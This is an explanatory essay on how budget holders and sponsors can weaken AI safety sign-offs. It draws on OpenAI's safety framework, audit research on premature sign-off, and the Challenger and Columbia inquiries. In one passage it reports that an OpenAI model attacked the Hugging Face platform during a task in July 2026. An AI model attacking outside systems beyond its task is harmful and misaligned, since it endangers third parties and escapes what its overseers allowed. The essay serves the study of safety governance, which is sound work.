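# Funder pressure on AI safety review: how control of the budget can override a safety sign-off, and what guards against it

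## What is a safety sign-off, and who controls the money behind it?

A safety sign-off is a recorded judgement, by a named person or body, that an AI system is safe enough to train further, to use inside the company that built it, or to release. Most leading AI companies sign off on their models under a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards, and who decides. Other people control the salaries, computing time and schedule that reviewers need to assess the models, and some of those people want the models released. Funder pressure is the influence that comes with that control. It may come from a sponsor (an outside party whose money the project depends on) or a budget holder (the person or unit inside the company that controls money, staff and schedule).

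Funder pressure on reviewers is older than AI. Engineers who certify spacecraft and accountants who audit banks have long faced it, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from software testing and the economics of organisations.

### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, describes how a model is released, and the April 2025 version is detailed enough to trace one model through the process. Astra, which OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026, is a good example because it reached the framework's highest danger level.

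OpenAI's review starts with automated tests, which measure proxies for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI decides in advance what score on a test suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

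In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a task. On 7 August OpenAI announced a pause in internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

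Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the protection against each possibility, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The SAG's recommendations go to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy written in May 2026 in response to Californian and European rules, also requires the company to document why it finds the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

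The SAG can advise at every step. The company must justify in writing the overall risk it accepts, but it doesn't have to answer each of the SAG's objections. The SAG can also delay a release by asking for more tests, but only for as long as the chief executive will wait. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster" and that leadership may decide without it. The SAG has no veto, meaning a power to block a release unless a specified higher body overrules it. The board could stop a release, if it can hold out against the company's investors.

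The chief executive or designee also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and decides what resources the framework gets. The staff below the panel can also change. According to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that relays the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which specialised in assessing the gravest risks, in late July 2026 and spread its work across other teams, though the framework stayed in force.

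The newest account of the path, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), describes a safety review at each move from research to internal use to outside release. OpenAI says it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, to meet its safety standards. That hold could equally reflect a strong reviewer or a cautious chief executive. OpenAI also writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which is looser than the 2025 text, where the group assesses every covered deployment. A blog post is weak evidence that the rule has changed, but the difference matters because a reviewer is in a weaker position if the company can choose whether to consult it.

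Other companies' policies are often vaguer on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. Ten of the twelve got at least half marks for describing how they make go/no-go decisions, but the study found that most of them don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came closest to a veto, with a Responsible Scaling Officer who was responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions. The scores are based on what companies have written down, and practice may be better or worse.

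### Who can withhold what

Investors and customers have no role in the steps OpenAI has published. They influence the process through the people who do, and how much influence each investor or customer has depends on what they could withdraw.

| Who holds the money | What they can withhold |
|---|---|
| Investor | The next round of funding, or later instalments of a sum already promised |
| Parent company | The annual budget, new posts, the chief executive's job |
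| Cloud supplier | Computing capacity for training and testing, or a favourable price for it |
| Large customer | A contract, a renewal, a payment that falls due on delivery |
| Government agency | Contracts and grants, and in some fields permits or access to secret information |
| Philanthropic funder | The renewal of a grant, which matters most to non-profit developers and outside evaluators |
| Internal budget holder | The reviewer's staff, computing time, place in the schedule, pay and reappointment |

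A funder's leverage depends on how quickly the company could replace the money. A firm with hundreds of customers can afford to lose one over a delayed launch, but a firm with a single supplier of computing power has much less room to resist pressure. Funders can also push for caution, as when a customer refuses to buy a model until someone has tested it.

The last row differs from the others because the internal budget holder deals with the reviewer directly. An investor who wants an earlier launch has to persuade the chief executive, while a budget holder can allot two weeks for testing instead of six.

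### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$, and a higher chance costs each of them more effort. A boss who has learned the facts picks her own favourite. A boss who has not learned them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice could be worse. Her expected payoff is

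$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

Here $B$ is the boss's profit from her preferred project, $\alpha$ is the share of that profit she can expect if the subordinate's preferred project goes ahead, and $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort. The middle term reflects the subordinate's real authority, because the subordinate decides with probability $(1-E)e$ even though the boss keeps every formal right.

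Suppose a chief executive has a 20% chance of mastering the evidence on a model herself, and the reviewer an 80% chance. The reviewer's view then carries the decision in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of cases. Cut the testing time until the reviewer's chance is 30%, and the figure falls to 24%. Nobody has altered the reviewer's mandate. (The budget cut is an addition to the model. For Aghion and Tirole real authority follows information, so money matters here only because it buys information.)

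One of the model's assumptions fits AI releases badly. It assumes that when neither party knows anything, nothing goes ahead, because both fear a disastrous choice. A company with an announced launch date may instead release unless someone gives it a reason to stop. Requiring a sign-off before every release restores the model's default of not proceeding, while allowing leadership to proceed without the reviewer weakens it.

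The subordinate with real authority may also be the development team, which knows the system best. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is written. A panel that first learns about a model from a finished report is in much the same position.

In their analysis, a veto gives a subordinate more reason to investigate, because the findings will count if the boss cannot overrule them. But the boss loses control over the choice, and that loss grows as the two parties' aims diverge.

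### Three kinds of independence

The engineering body IEEE (2005) defined three kinds of independence for software reviewers in an annex to the 2004 edition of its verification standard, IEEE 1012. Reviewers have technical independence if they took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the system and use their own test tools, or at least check any tools they share with the developers. They have managerial independence if they answer to an organisation outside the project, choose what to examine and when, and can report findings without the developers' prior approval. They have financial independence if an organisation separate from the developers controls the review budget, so that nobody can divert the money halfway through. A Malaysian government guide, JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, takes the same three kinds from the 2012 edition and asks for them "both in reality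 and perceptions". The current edition, from IEEE (2025), extends to whole systems and hardware as well as software.

A reviewer can have two of these kinds of independence and lack the third. In what IEEE calls the modified form, a lead contractor manages a large programme, builds some or all of the system, and hires the reviewers. The reviewers have their own staff and a separate budget, which gives them technical and financial independence. But they report to the contractor whose work they are checking, so their managerial independence is compromised. An AI company would create the same arrangement if it gave a safety team protected computing time but had the team report to the head of product.

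Whether a separate budget makes a reviewer financially independent is debatable, since it protects the reviewer only if the people under review cannot cut it. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a review of Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s, describes the modified form less favourably, with reviewers who take both direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers. The Academies' committee also found that a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme's management, but got part of its money for this work from the programme.

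A reviewer can be independent of one group and still depend on another. OpenAI's SAG may be independent of the team that built a given model, but it depends on the chief executive, who appoints it, funds the work around it and then decides whether to accept its advice.

### Open override and erosion

An override is a decision to proceed against a reviewer's recorded objection. It can be legitimate if an accountable person makes it openly and records the reasons alongside the objection, so that a board or a regulator can later judge both. OpenAI's framework includes terms for a related kind of decision. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it acknowledges the change publicly, and that its safeguards remain more protective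 than the other developer's. Because the rule and its reasons are public, Stelling and colleagues were able to object that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

Erosion happens before the sign-off, when someone shortens the tests, narrows the question or replaces the panel member most likely to object. The reviewer then signs off in good faith on what is left, so there is no objection on file to override. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of pressure. A company with none in five years may have cautious executives and persuasive reviewers, or its reviewers may never have seen the evidence that would have worried them. To tell which, an outsider needs records of what went into the review, such as the computing time requested and granted, the tests dropped, and the changes in panel membership.

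A change to a company's governance framework can be a sensible adaptation or a weakened commitment. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its framework, with justifications, within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that when companies give no such account, outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of change was made.

### The budget holder's case

Delay costs money, and so does monitoring. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, was still on hold in mid-August. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after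 AI agents hacked startup*). Users also wait longer for any benefit from the model, and a less careful competitor may reach them first.

Reviewers also make mistakes. They can pass a dangerous model, because a test score shows only the minimum a model can do, or hold back a harmless one. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This is prudent but will produce some false alarms. A reviewer who is held responsible only for disasters has a strong incentive to keep asking for more tests.

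The SAG's mandate covers only the risk of severe harm in a few categories, so somebody else has to weigh that risk against payroll, legal duties, customers' needs, and other safety work that could use the same computing time. Independence can also slow a review. The Air Force told the National Academies committee that the farther reviewers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for auditors who report to the board, but lists friction and capture by senior management among the proposal's limits.

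This is a good reason to give the final decision to someone who can see the whole company, but a much weaker reason to let that person also decide how many weeks, staff and processors the reviewer gets. IEEE's scheme treats the reporting line and the budget separately. A chief executive could keep the right to overrule a reviewer while the board, or some other body, controlled the review's budget.

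## How can a budget holder change a safety decision without ordering it?

A budget holder can weaken a review in at least seven ways before anyone signs it off: by fixing the launch date first, narrowing the scope of the tests, withholding staff or computing time, reversing the burden of proof, collecting second opinions until one is favourable, rewriting the threshold, or replacing the reviewer. Any of these can have an ordinary business reason, and some leave clearer traces than others. The best measurements of such pressure come from financial auditing, where accountants check a company's books under a deadline and a budget of hours.

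### Dates, scope and resources

Once a company has announced a launch date, a reviewer who finds a problem is asking it to go back on a public promise. Auditors in the United States often face a similar situation, because about 70% of public companies announce their annual earnings before the audit is complete, on average 16 days before the auditor's report. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments when Companies Release Earnings before Audit Completion* (Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder, 2018) reports an experiment on this with 114 auditors, mostly partners and senior managers. All read about the same fictional company, whose managers had made an aggressive estimate in its tax accounts. Some were told that the company had already published its earnings, and others that the announcement was still a draft.

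The auditors rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely they were to require a correction. When the company had an ordinary audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit), the average rating was 7.69 if the earnings were a draft and 6.46 if they were public. When the committee actively helped settle accounting disputes, the averages were 8.12 and 7.79, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop from 7.69 to 6.46 narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold on a two-sided test, though the study's main planned comparison passes it.

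Nobody in the experiment told the auditors to accept the estimate. About 70% of them thought their peers would have judged it the same way whatever the timing, which Bhaskar and colleagues took to suggest that the effect is unconscious. In a 2003 experiment by Kadous and colleagues, auditors were instead less willing to accept a doubtful figure that was already public. Few companies then published figures before the audit was finished, so the pressure may have been too obvious to work. Announced dates may therefore do more harm where they are routine. They are also the easiest of the seven routes to trace, since anyone can compare the announcement date with the date the tests ended.

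A budget holder can narrow the scope of a review so that the reviewer honestly answers a smaller question. Reviewers might test a model in a chat window, for example, but not with the software tools that customers will connect to it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that companies design internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible, and that the tests assume a typical adult user. A sign-off based on such tests is little evidence that the product is safe for a lonely fourteen-year-old. The paper bases its argument on incentives and past incidents, and doesn't measure how often anyone narrows a test plan.

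Outside reviewers have the same problem. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Comparing the first test plan with the one the reviewers carried out can show that the scope was narrowed, but not if nobody keeps the first plan or if reviewers learn to propose only what the budget holder will approve.

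A shortage of staff or computing time can be traced if the reviewer asks for more and someone records the refusal. But pressure on one review can also weaken another. In 2003 and 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced rules that shortened the filing deadlines for one group of companies and made their audits longer. *Unexpected Consequences*, a study of those rules, found that they strained auditors' resources and that this harmed companies outside the group. An AI company that moves its reviewers onto a flagship model could weaken the review of a smaller one in the same way, and the smaller model's schedule and budget would look normal.

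### Changing the question, or the person who answers it

A reviewer normally asks whether the evidence shows that a system is safe enough. The budget holder can instead ask the reviewer to prove that it is unsafe, as engineers who opposed launching the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 said their managers had done. Whoever has the burden of proof loses when there is little evidence, so this change matters most when the reviewer has had little time to gather it. The wording of a sign-off form may show the change, for example if "no evidence of unacceptable risk" has replaced "evidence that the risk is acceptable", but there may be no record if the budget holder only asks the question aloud in a meeting.

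The budget holder can fairly reply that nobody can prove a complex system completely safe, and that a reviewer who demands such proof will block everything. Both sides can avoid this argument by agreeing beforehand on the failure rate they will tolerate and how confident they need to be that the system meets it.

Second opinions are often sensible because reviewers make mistakes, but they become a problem when the company stops asking as soon as it hears the answer it wants. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 20% chance, an invented figure, of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the company can ask up to three reviewers, the chance that at least one approves is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, and with five it is 67%. Real reviewers share methods and blind spots, so the increase would usually be smaller.

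When a company quotes only favourable reviewers, the evidence is in the contracts and reports from the reviewers it left out. Outsiders rarely see these documents. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A company could also name all its reviewers in advance and commit to disclosing every opinion.

Changing a threshold can turn a failed test into a pass without changing the evidence. If the threshold is in a published safety framework, outsiders can compare dated versions to see whether it changed before or after the result. But many important numbers, such as the test scores that OpenAI treats as warning signs, are set outside the framework, so a company could change them without editing it. New evidence can justify a change, for example if a test turns out to contain faulty questions. A record of who proposed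 the change, and whether they had already seen the model's score, would help distinguish a justified change from one made to get a pass.

Replacing or sidelining a reviewer leaves traces in personnel files, panel membership and meeting attendance lists. These records show that someone left but seldom why, because a punishment looks much the same on paper as a reorganisation or an expired term. The remaining colleagues may conclude that the reviewer was punished and soften their next report, which leaves no trace.

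### When shipping early pays

A budget holder can use these routes without malice, and without believing that the model is safe. It is enough that the sponsor pays most of the cost of waiting and only part of the cost of a disaster. A simple model has the sponsor release when

$$D > s \cdot p \cdot H$$

Here $D$ is the sponsor's loss from the delay, $H$ is the harm a disaster would do to everyone, $p$ is the amount by which more testing would reduce the probability of a disaster, and $s$ is the share of the harm that the sponsor would bear.

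In a hypothetical case, another round of testing would delay the launch at a cost of $100 million and lower the probability of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost $50 billion, of which the sponsor would bear 10%. The testing is then worth $500 million to society (1% of $50 billion) but only $50 million to the sponsor. A sponsor that counts only its own losses would therefore launch without the testing, even though the testing is worth more to society than it costs.

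Both used the same estimate of the danger. With these figures, the sponsor would wait only if it bore more than 20% of the harm, and its interest would conflict with society's whenever a delay cost between $50 million and $500 million. An executive whose bonus depends on the sponsor's return has the same incentive, and also controls the reviewer's schedule.

Legal liability raises $s$ if victims can show which company caused the harm and the company can pay. A firm with $5 billion in assets cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, however strict the law, so damages alone cannot raise its share above 10%. Insurance would make more money available to victims, but it also moves the loss from the company to the insurer, which lowers $s$ unless the insurer charges more for a poorly tested model or refuses to cover it. Insurers have asked whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, and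 Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly.

Reputation raises $s$ if customers would leave a company after a disaster. Its competitors would lose some trust too, but the company has no reason to count that loss. Reputation also affects the other side of the inequality, because a company that misses an announced date may lose standing with customers and investors.

The model counts only the sponsor's cost of delay, but users lose something too. If waiting would deprive them of benefits worth another $600 million, the total cost of delay would be $700 million, and society should also prefer to ship. The model also ignores competitors. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous AI system, one company's extra testing may do little to lower the world's risk. Finally, the model assumes that the company will act on what the tests find, since otherwise $p$ is zero.

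Its weakest assumption is that everyone knows $p$. A sales forecast shows the cost of a delay, but working out what more testing would achieve requires investigation, and the budget holder decides how much of that investigation to fund.

### What lost time costs in evidence

For failures that occur at random, the cost of a shorter test is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model fails dangerously once in 500 runs on average. The probability of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent runs is

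$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

At 300 runs a week, a budget holder who cuts testing from five weeks to one reduces the number of runs from 1,500 to 300 and the chance of discovery from 95% to 45%.

Suppose the reviewer sees no failures in $n$ runs. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the usual estimate of how high it could be is a 95% upper bound, the highest rate $q$ that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. Solving $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ gives roughly $q = 3/n$. The bound is one failure in 500 after 1,500 clean runs, and one in 100 after 300. If customers ran the model a million times a day, there could be up to 2,000 failures a day under the first bound and 10,000 under the second.

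A summary of either test could truthfully say that the reviewers saw no failures, so a sign-off should give the number of runs. When there are too few runs to tell whether the model meets the company's limit, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is one failure in 500 runs. A reviewer with 300 clean runs cannot show whether the model exceeds it. The company must then wait if the rule requires proof of safety, but may ship if the rule requires proof of danger.

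The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the reviewer recognises failures. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten tasks provide much less evidence than 300 different tasks, and attackers will look for the inputs that make a model fail. More runs also bring diminishing returns. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about three million clean runs, so a budget holder can reasonably object that repetition is a poor use of time for the rarest disasters. Reviewers need other evidence for those, such as expert attempts to break the safeguards, but gathering it also takes time.

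### What auditors do when the hours run out

Financial auditors work through a programme of required steps and sign each one off when it is done. Researchers call it premature sign-off when an auditor signs for a required step without completing the work or noting the omission, and no other step covers it. This puts a false statement in the file, whereas a superior can check the decision to skip a step if the auditor records it.

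In the first large survey, by Rhode in 1978, most of the 1,526 American accountants had signed off audit procedures prematurely at some point. Alderman and Deitrick surveyed 274 auditors at all levels of the eight largest firms in 1982, and their results suggested that premature sign-off was more likely in parts of the audit that required less documentation. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, was more reassuring, concluding from another survey of the big firms that the practice was not uncommon but apparently not frequent.

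Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, found that such behaviour increased sharply as auditors came to see their budgets as close to unattainable. The fee that the client expected to pay was one influence on whether auditors thought a budget attainable, so a client could tighten a review without speaking to the person who carried it out. For a companion paper, *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms*, Otley and Pierce sent a postal survey to every audit senior in three large firms in Ireland. Seniors run the audit work from day to day, and about 60% of those who replied admitted to having signed off a step prematurely.

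*Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) reports a 1999 survey that repeated much of this with second- and third-year auditors at four of the five largest firms in Ireland. The survey got 130 usable replies from 316 questionnaires. Of these auditors, 72% admitted to premature sign-off, and 24% did it at least sometimes. Other shortcuts were more common: 43% at least sometimes accepted weak explanations from clients, and 36% biased their samples towards items less likely to cause trouble. When a budget was too tight, 93% at least sometimes worked harder and charged all their time properly, while only 33% asked for a bigger budget and got it.

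Pierce and Sweeney conclude that tight budgets were not the only cause of premature sign-off. Between the two Irish surveys, the share of auditors who at least sometimes lowered the quality of their work to meet a tight budget fell from 36% to 19%, but the average frequency of premature sign-off barely changed. *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996), which covered newly qualified accountants in Britain, linked shortcuts to budget pressure, to work that seemed unimportant, and to a belief that the firm tolerated shortcuts.

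Rates of premature sign-off differ so much between surveys that no single figure deserves much trust. Using the same question as the Irish studies, Malone and Roberts found that 25% of American auditors admitted to it, and Herrbach found 8% in France. National habits may explain some of the difference, but so may how candid the respondents were. Among Pierce and Sweeney's respondents, 28% said they had never signed off prematurely, but only 6% believed that auditors in general never did.

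To measure the effect of candour, Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (*A comparative examination of auditor premature sign-offs*, 1997) asked some auditors directly whether they had signed off prematurely and asked others by randomised response. This technique uses a chance device, such as a coin, to hide what any individual has admitted while letting researchers estimate the rate for the group. They reported that over 78% of the randomised-response group had signed off prematurely, on average almost ten times in a year. Auditors who answered directly reported significantly less premature sign-off. Simple surveys therefore probably understate the problem, perhaps by a lot.

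Researchers can also avoid embarrassing auditors by asking them about somebody else. Bernardi and Arnold, in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, gave 494 auditors from five large American firms a story about a colleague who needs more time to check a client's inventory, and whose supervisor refuses it. The auditors estimated a 6.8% chance that the colleague would stop when the hours ran out and sign off anyway, and about a 60% chance that the colleague would finish the work and conceal some or all of the extra hours. The estimate for premature sign-off was much the same whether the audit as a whole was slightly or well over budget. These are predictions about an imaginary person's single decision, rather than a year's work, and they come from auditors who happened to be in the office that day.

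Evidence from official deadlines doesn't depend on what auditors admit. *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017) studied SEC rules that made companies file their annual reports earlier. The quality of reported earnings fell, but only where the new deadline made the auditor report sooner. This is the strongest sign that lost time does damage, although it doesn't isolate the effect on auditors, because an earlier deadline also hurries the accountants who prepare the figures.

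Later research has not settled how large the effect is. In a systematic review of Asian studies, Joshi (2025) found mixed evidence on time-budget pressure and audit quality. Many researchers still rely on small questionnaires, such as the survey of 96 auditors by Samagaio, Francisco and colleagues (2025). It is also unclear whether tighter budgets always lead to more premature sign-off. Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan (2006) found that it rose as budgets tightened but fell again when they became extremely tight, perhaps because an impossible budget gives auditors an excuse to overrun it openly.

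Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022), in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, got no clear answer on premature sign-off under budget pressure from 145 auditors at Britain's four largest firms. But trainees said that senior colleagues told them to work faster to meet deadlines, while the senior colleagues said they hardly ever did. Either group could be not being fully truthful. A senior auditor may also mention a deadline in passing and a trainee may hear an instruction. If an investigator then asked both whether there had been an order, they could give conflicting answers and both be honest.

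Auditors who hide their extra hours may do better work than those who sign off early, but they also hide the evidence that the budget was too small. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, the hidden time came to about 5% of the hours auditors charged correctly. Bernardi and Arnold point out that managers use recorded hours to plan later audits, so the next budget may be unachievable from the start. A safety team that works weekends to finish a two-week review creates the same false record, and the budget holder can cite it as proof that two weeks is enough.

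## What did spaceflight and aviation learn when schedules overrode engineers?

Official inquiries into the loss of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, and into two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, found that the engineers who checked safety depended on managers with deadlines to meet. NASA and the US Congress responded by giving reviewers separate funding, a separate chain of command or legal protection. These reforms made it easier to object but did not remove the pressure. The investigators could question witnesses and read internal documents, so their reports show how a decision changed in more detail than surveys of auditors can.

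### The night before *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made its solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments against hot gas. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C), far colder than on any earlier flight. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, later took testimony from most of the people involved in what followed.

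In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's engineers told NASA that cold rubber would be harder and would take longer to seal the joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that after the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), he had seen jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had passed the first seal. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below that temperature. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

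Most of the NASA managers on the call were from Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. The managers had some technical grounds for doubt. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when they asked him to.

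Thiokol asked to leave the line for five minutes but was gone for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch, and nobody on the line objected when NASA asked for other views.

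Hardy's promise had in effect given Thiokol a veto, and NASA's managers argued until Thiokol gave it up. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer". No witness described a threat to the contract, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Lund gave a different explanation, testifying that he was used to proving to Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night he felt he had to prove they were not, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

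The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, shortly afterwards to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings because he thought the issue had been resolved at his level. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

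The engineers had better evidence than they managed to present that night. The discussion had centred on flights with damaged seals, and damage seemed to occur in both cold and warm weather. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had seal damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

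$$\frac{7}{24}\times\frac{6}{23}\times\frac{5}{22}\times\frac{4}{21} \approx 0.0033$$

or about 1 in 300. This calculation could not have told anyone how the seals would behave at 26°F, but it would have been a good answer to the claim that temperature didn't matter. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved.

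### Rule-breaking or habit?

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission found that managers had known or should have known that the joints in *Challenger*'s boosters were hazardous, and had failed to tell senior officials. *Challenger* is often described in stronger terms, as a story of managers who knew the danger and gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan challenged that story in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that years of accepted damage had changed what they regarded as normal.

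Engineers found unexpected damage, investigated it, and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and a formal review accepted their reasoning. They then compared the next case of damage with the one they had already accepted, rather than with the original design, which allowed no damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, schedule and cost pressure mattered chiefly because it had shaped the organisation's habits over the years.

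Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence fits this account. Since 1982, NASA had classed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a primary seal failed in 1985, the booster project placed a formal constraint on launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's tracking system recorded no anomaly because the project did not classify seal erosion as one. Even Boisjoly had a technical argument for continuing to fly in normal weather.

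Vaughan also pointed out that losing a shuttle would cost NASA and Thiokol far more than a delay, so a manager making a rational financial calculation would have waited. That argument rebuts only the idea that managers knew how great the danger was. A manager who had come to think the risk was small could still give in to a customer. Vaughan's account is the better explanation of why flying with damaged seals seemed reasonable by January 1986, but it explains less well why Thiokol's managers changed their answer in half an hour. Mason did mention one technical point that had not come across earlier, that O-rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed in tests, but those tests gave little evidence of how cold rubber would behave.

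The two explanations have different remedies. A reviewer with a protected salary can resist a customer more easily, but may still approve a dangerous design after seeing the same damage accepted twenty times. To guard against that, someone outside the project must decide what counts as an anomaly and who may waive a requirement.

### *Columbia* and the February deadline

Seventeen years later, the *Columbia* investigators recommended exactly that. A piece of insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to treat foam strikes much as it had treated seal damage. Foam had fallen off on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers saw it mainly as a maintenance problem.

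NASA had also committed itself to launching Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the core of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. The station was badly over budget, and the White House and Congress were treating the date as a test of whether NASA could manage its programmes. Some managers had a screensaver that counted down to it. After foam hit another shuttle in October 2002, the programme chose not to classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required it to deal with the problem before flying again. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers cancelled the request. The board observed that engineers were again expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe.

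The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and could do little detailed analysis of their own. The board had expected a much stronger organisation than the "silent safety" system of 1986, which budget cuts had left short of staff, independence and authority. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to Warwick, who covered the board's report for FlightGlobal.

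The board recommended an independent technical authority with control over the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver to them. It would decide which events were anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under this design, Mulloy would have needed approval to waive his own project's launch constraint from somebody who gained nothing from launching on time.

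The board called deadlines an important management tool, but wanted NASA to check regularly that it understood and accepted any extra risk it was taking to meet them (Spaceflight Now reproduced the recommendation).

### How a dissent travels through NASA

NASA first set up two groups of experts. Its Engineering and Safety Center brought in specialists from across the country to run their own tests and analyses, according to NASA's plan for applying the lessons of *Columbia* to the space station (NASA, 2004). The chief engineer also appointed senior engineers as "warrant holders", each responsible for the standards in one field. NASA soon replaced the warrant holders with a broader system, which it still uses. Engineering, safety and medical staff each have their own technical authorities, who report outside the programmes they check and have separate funding.

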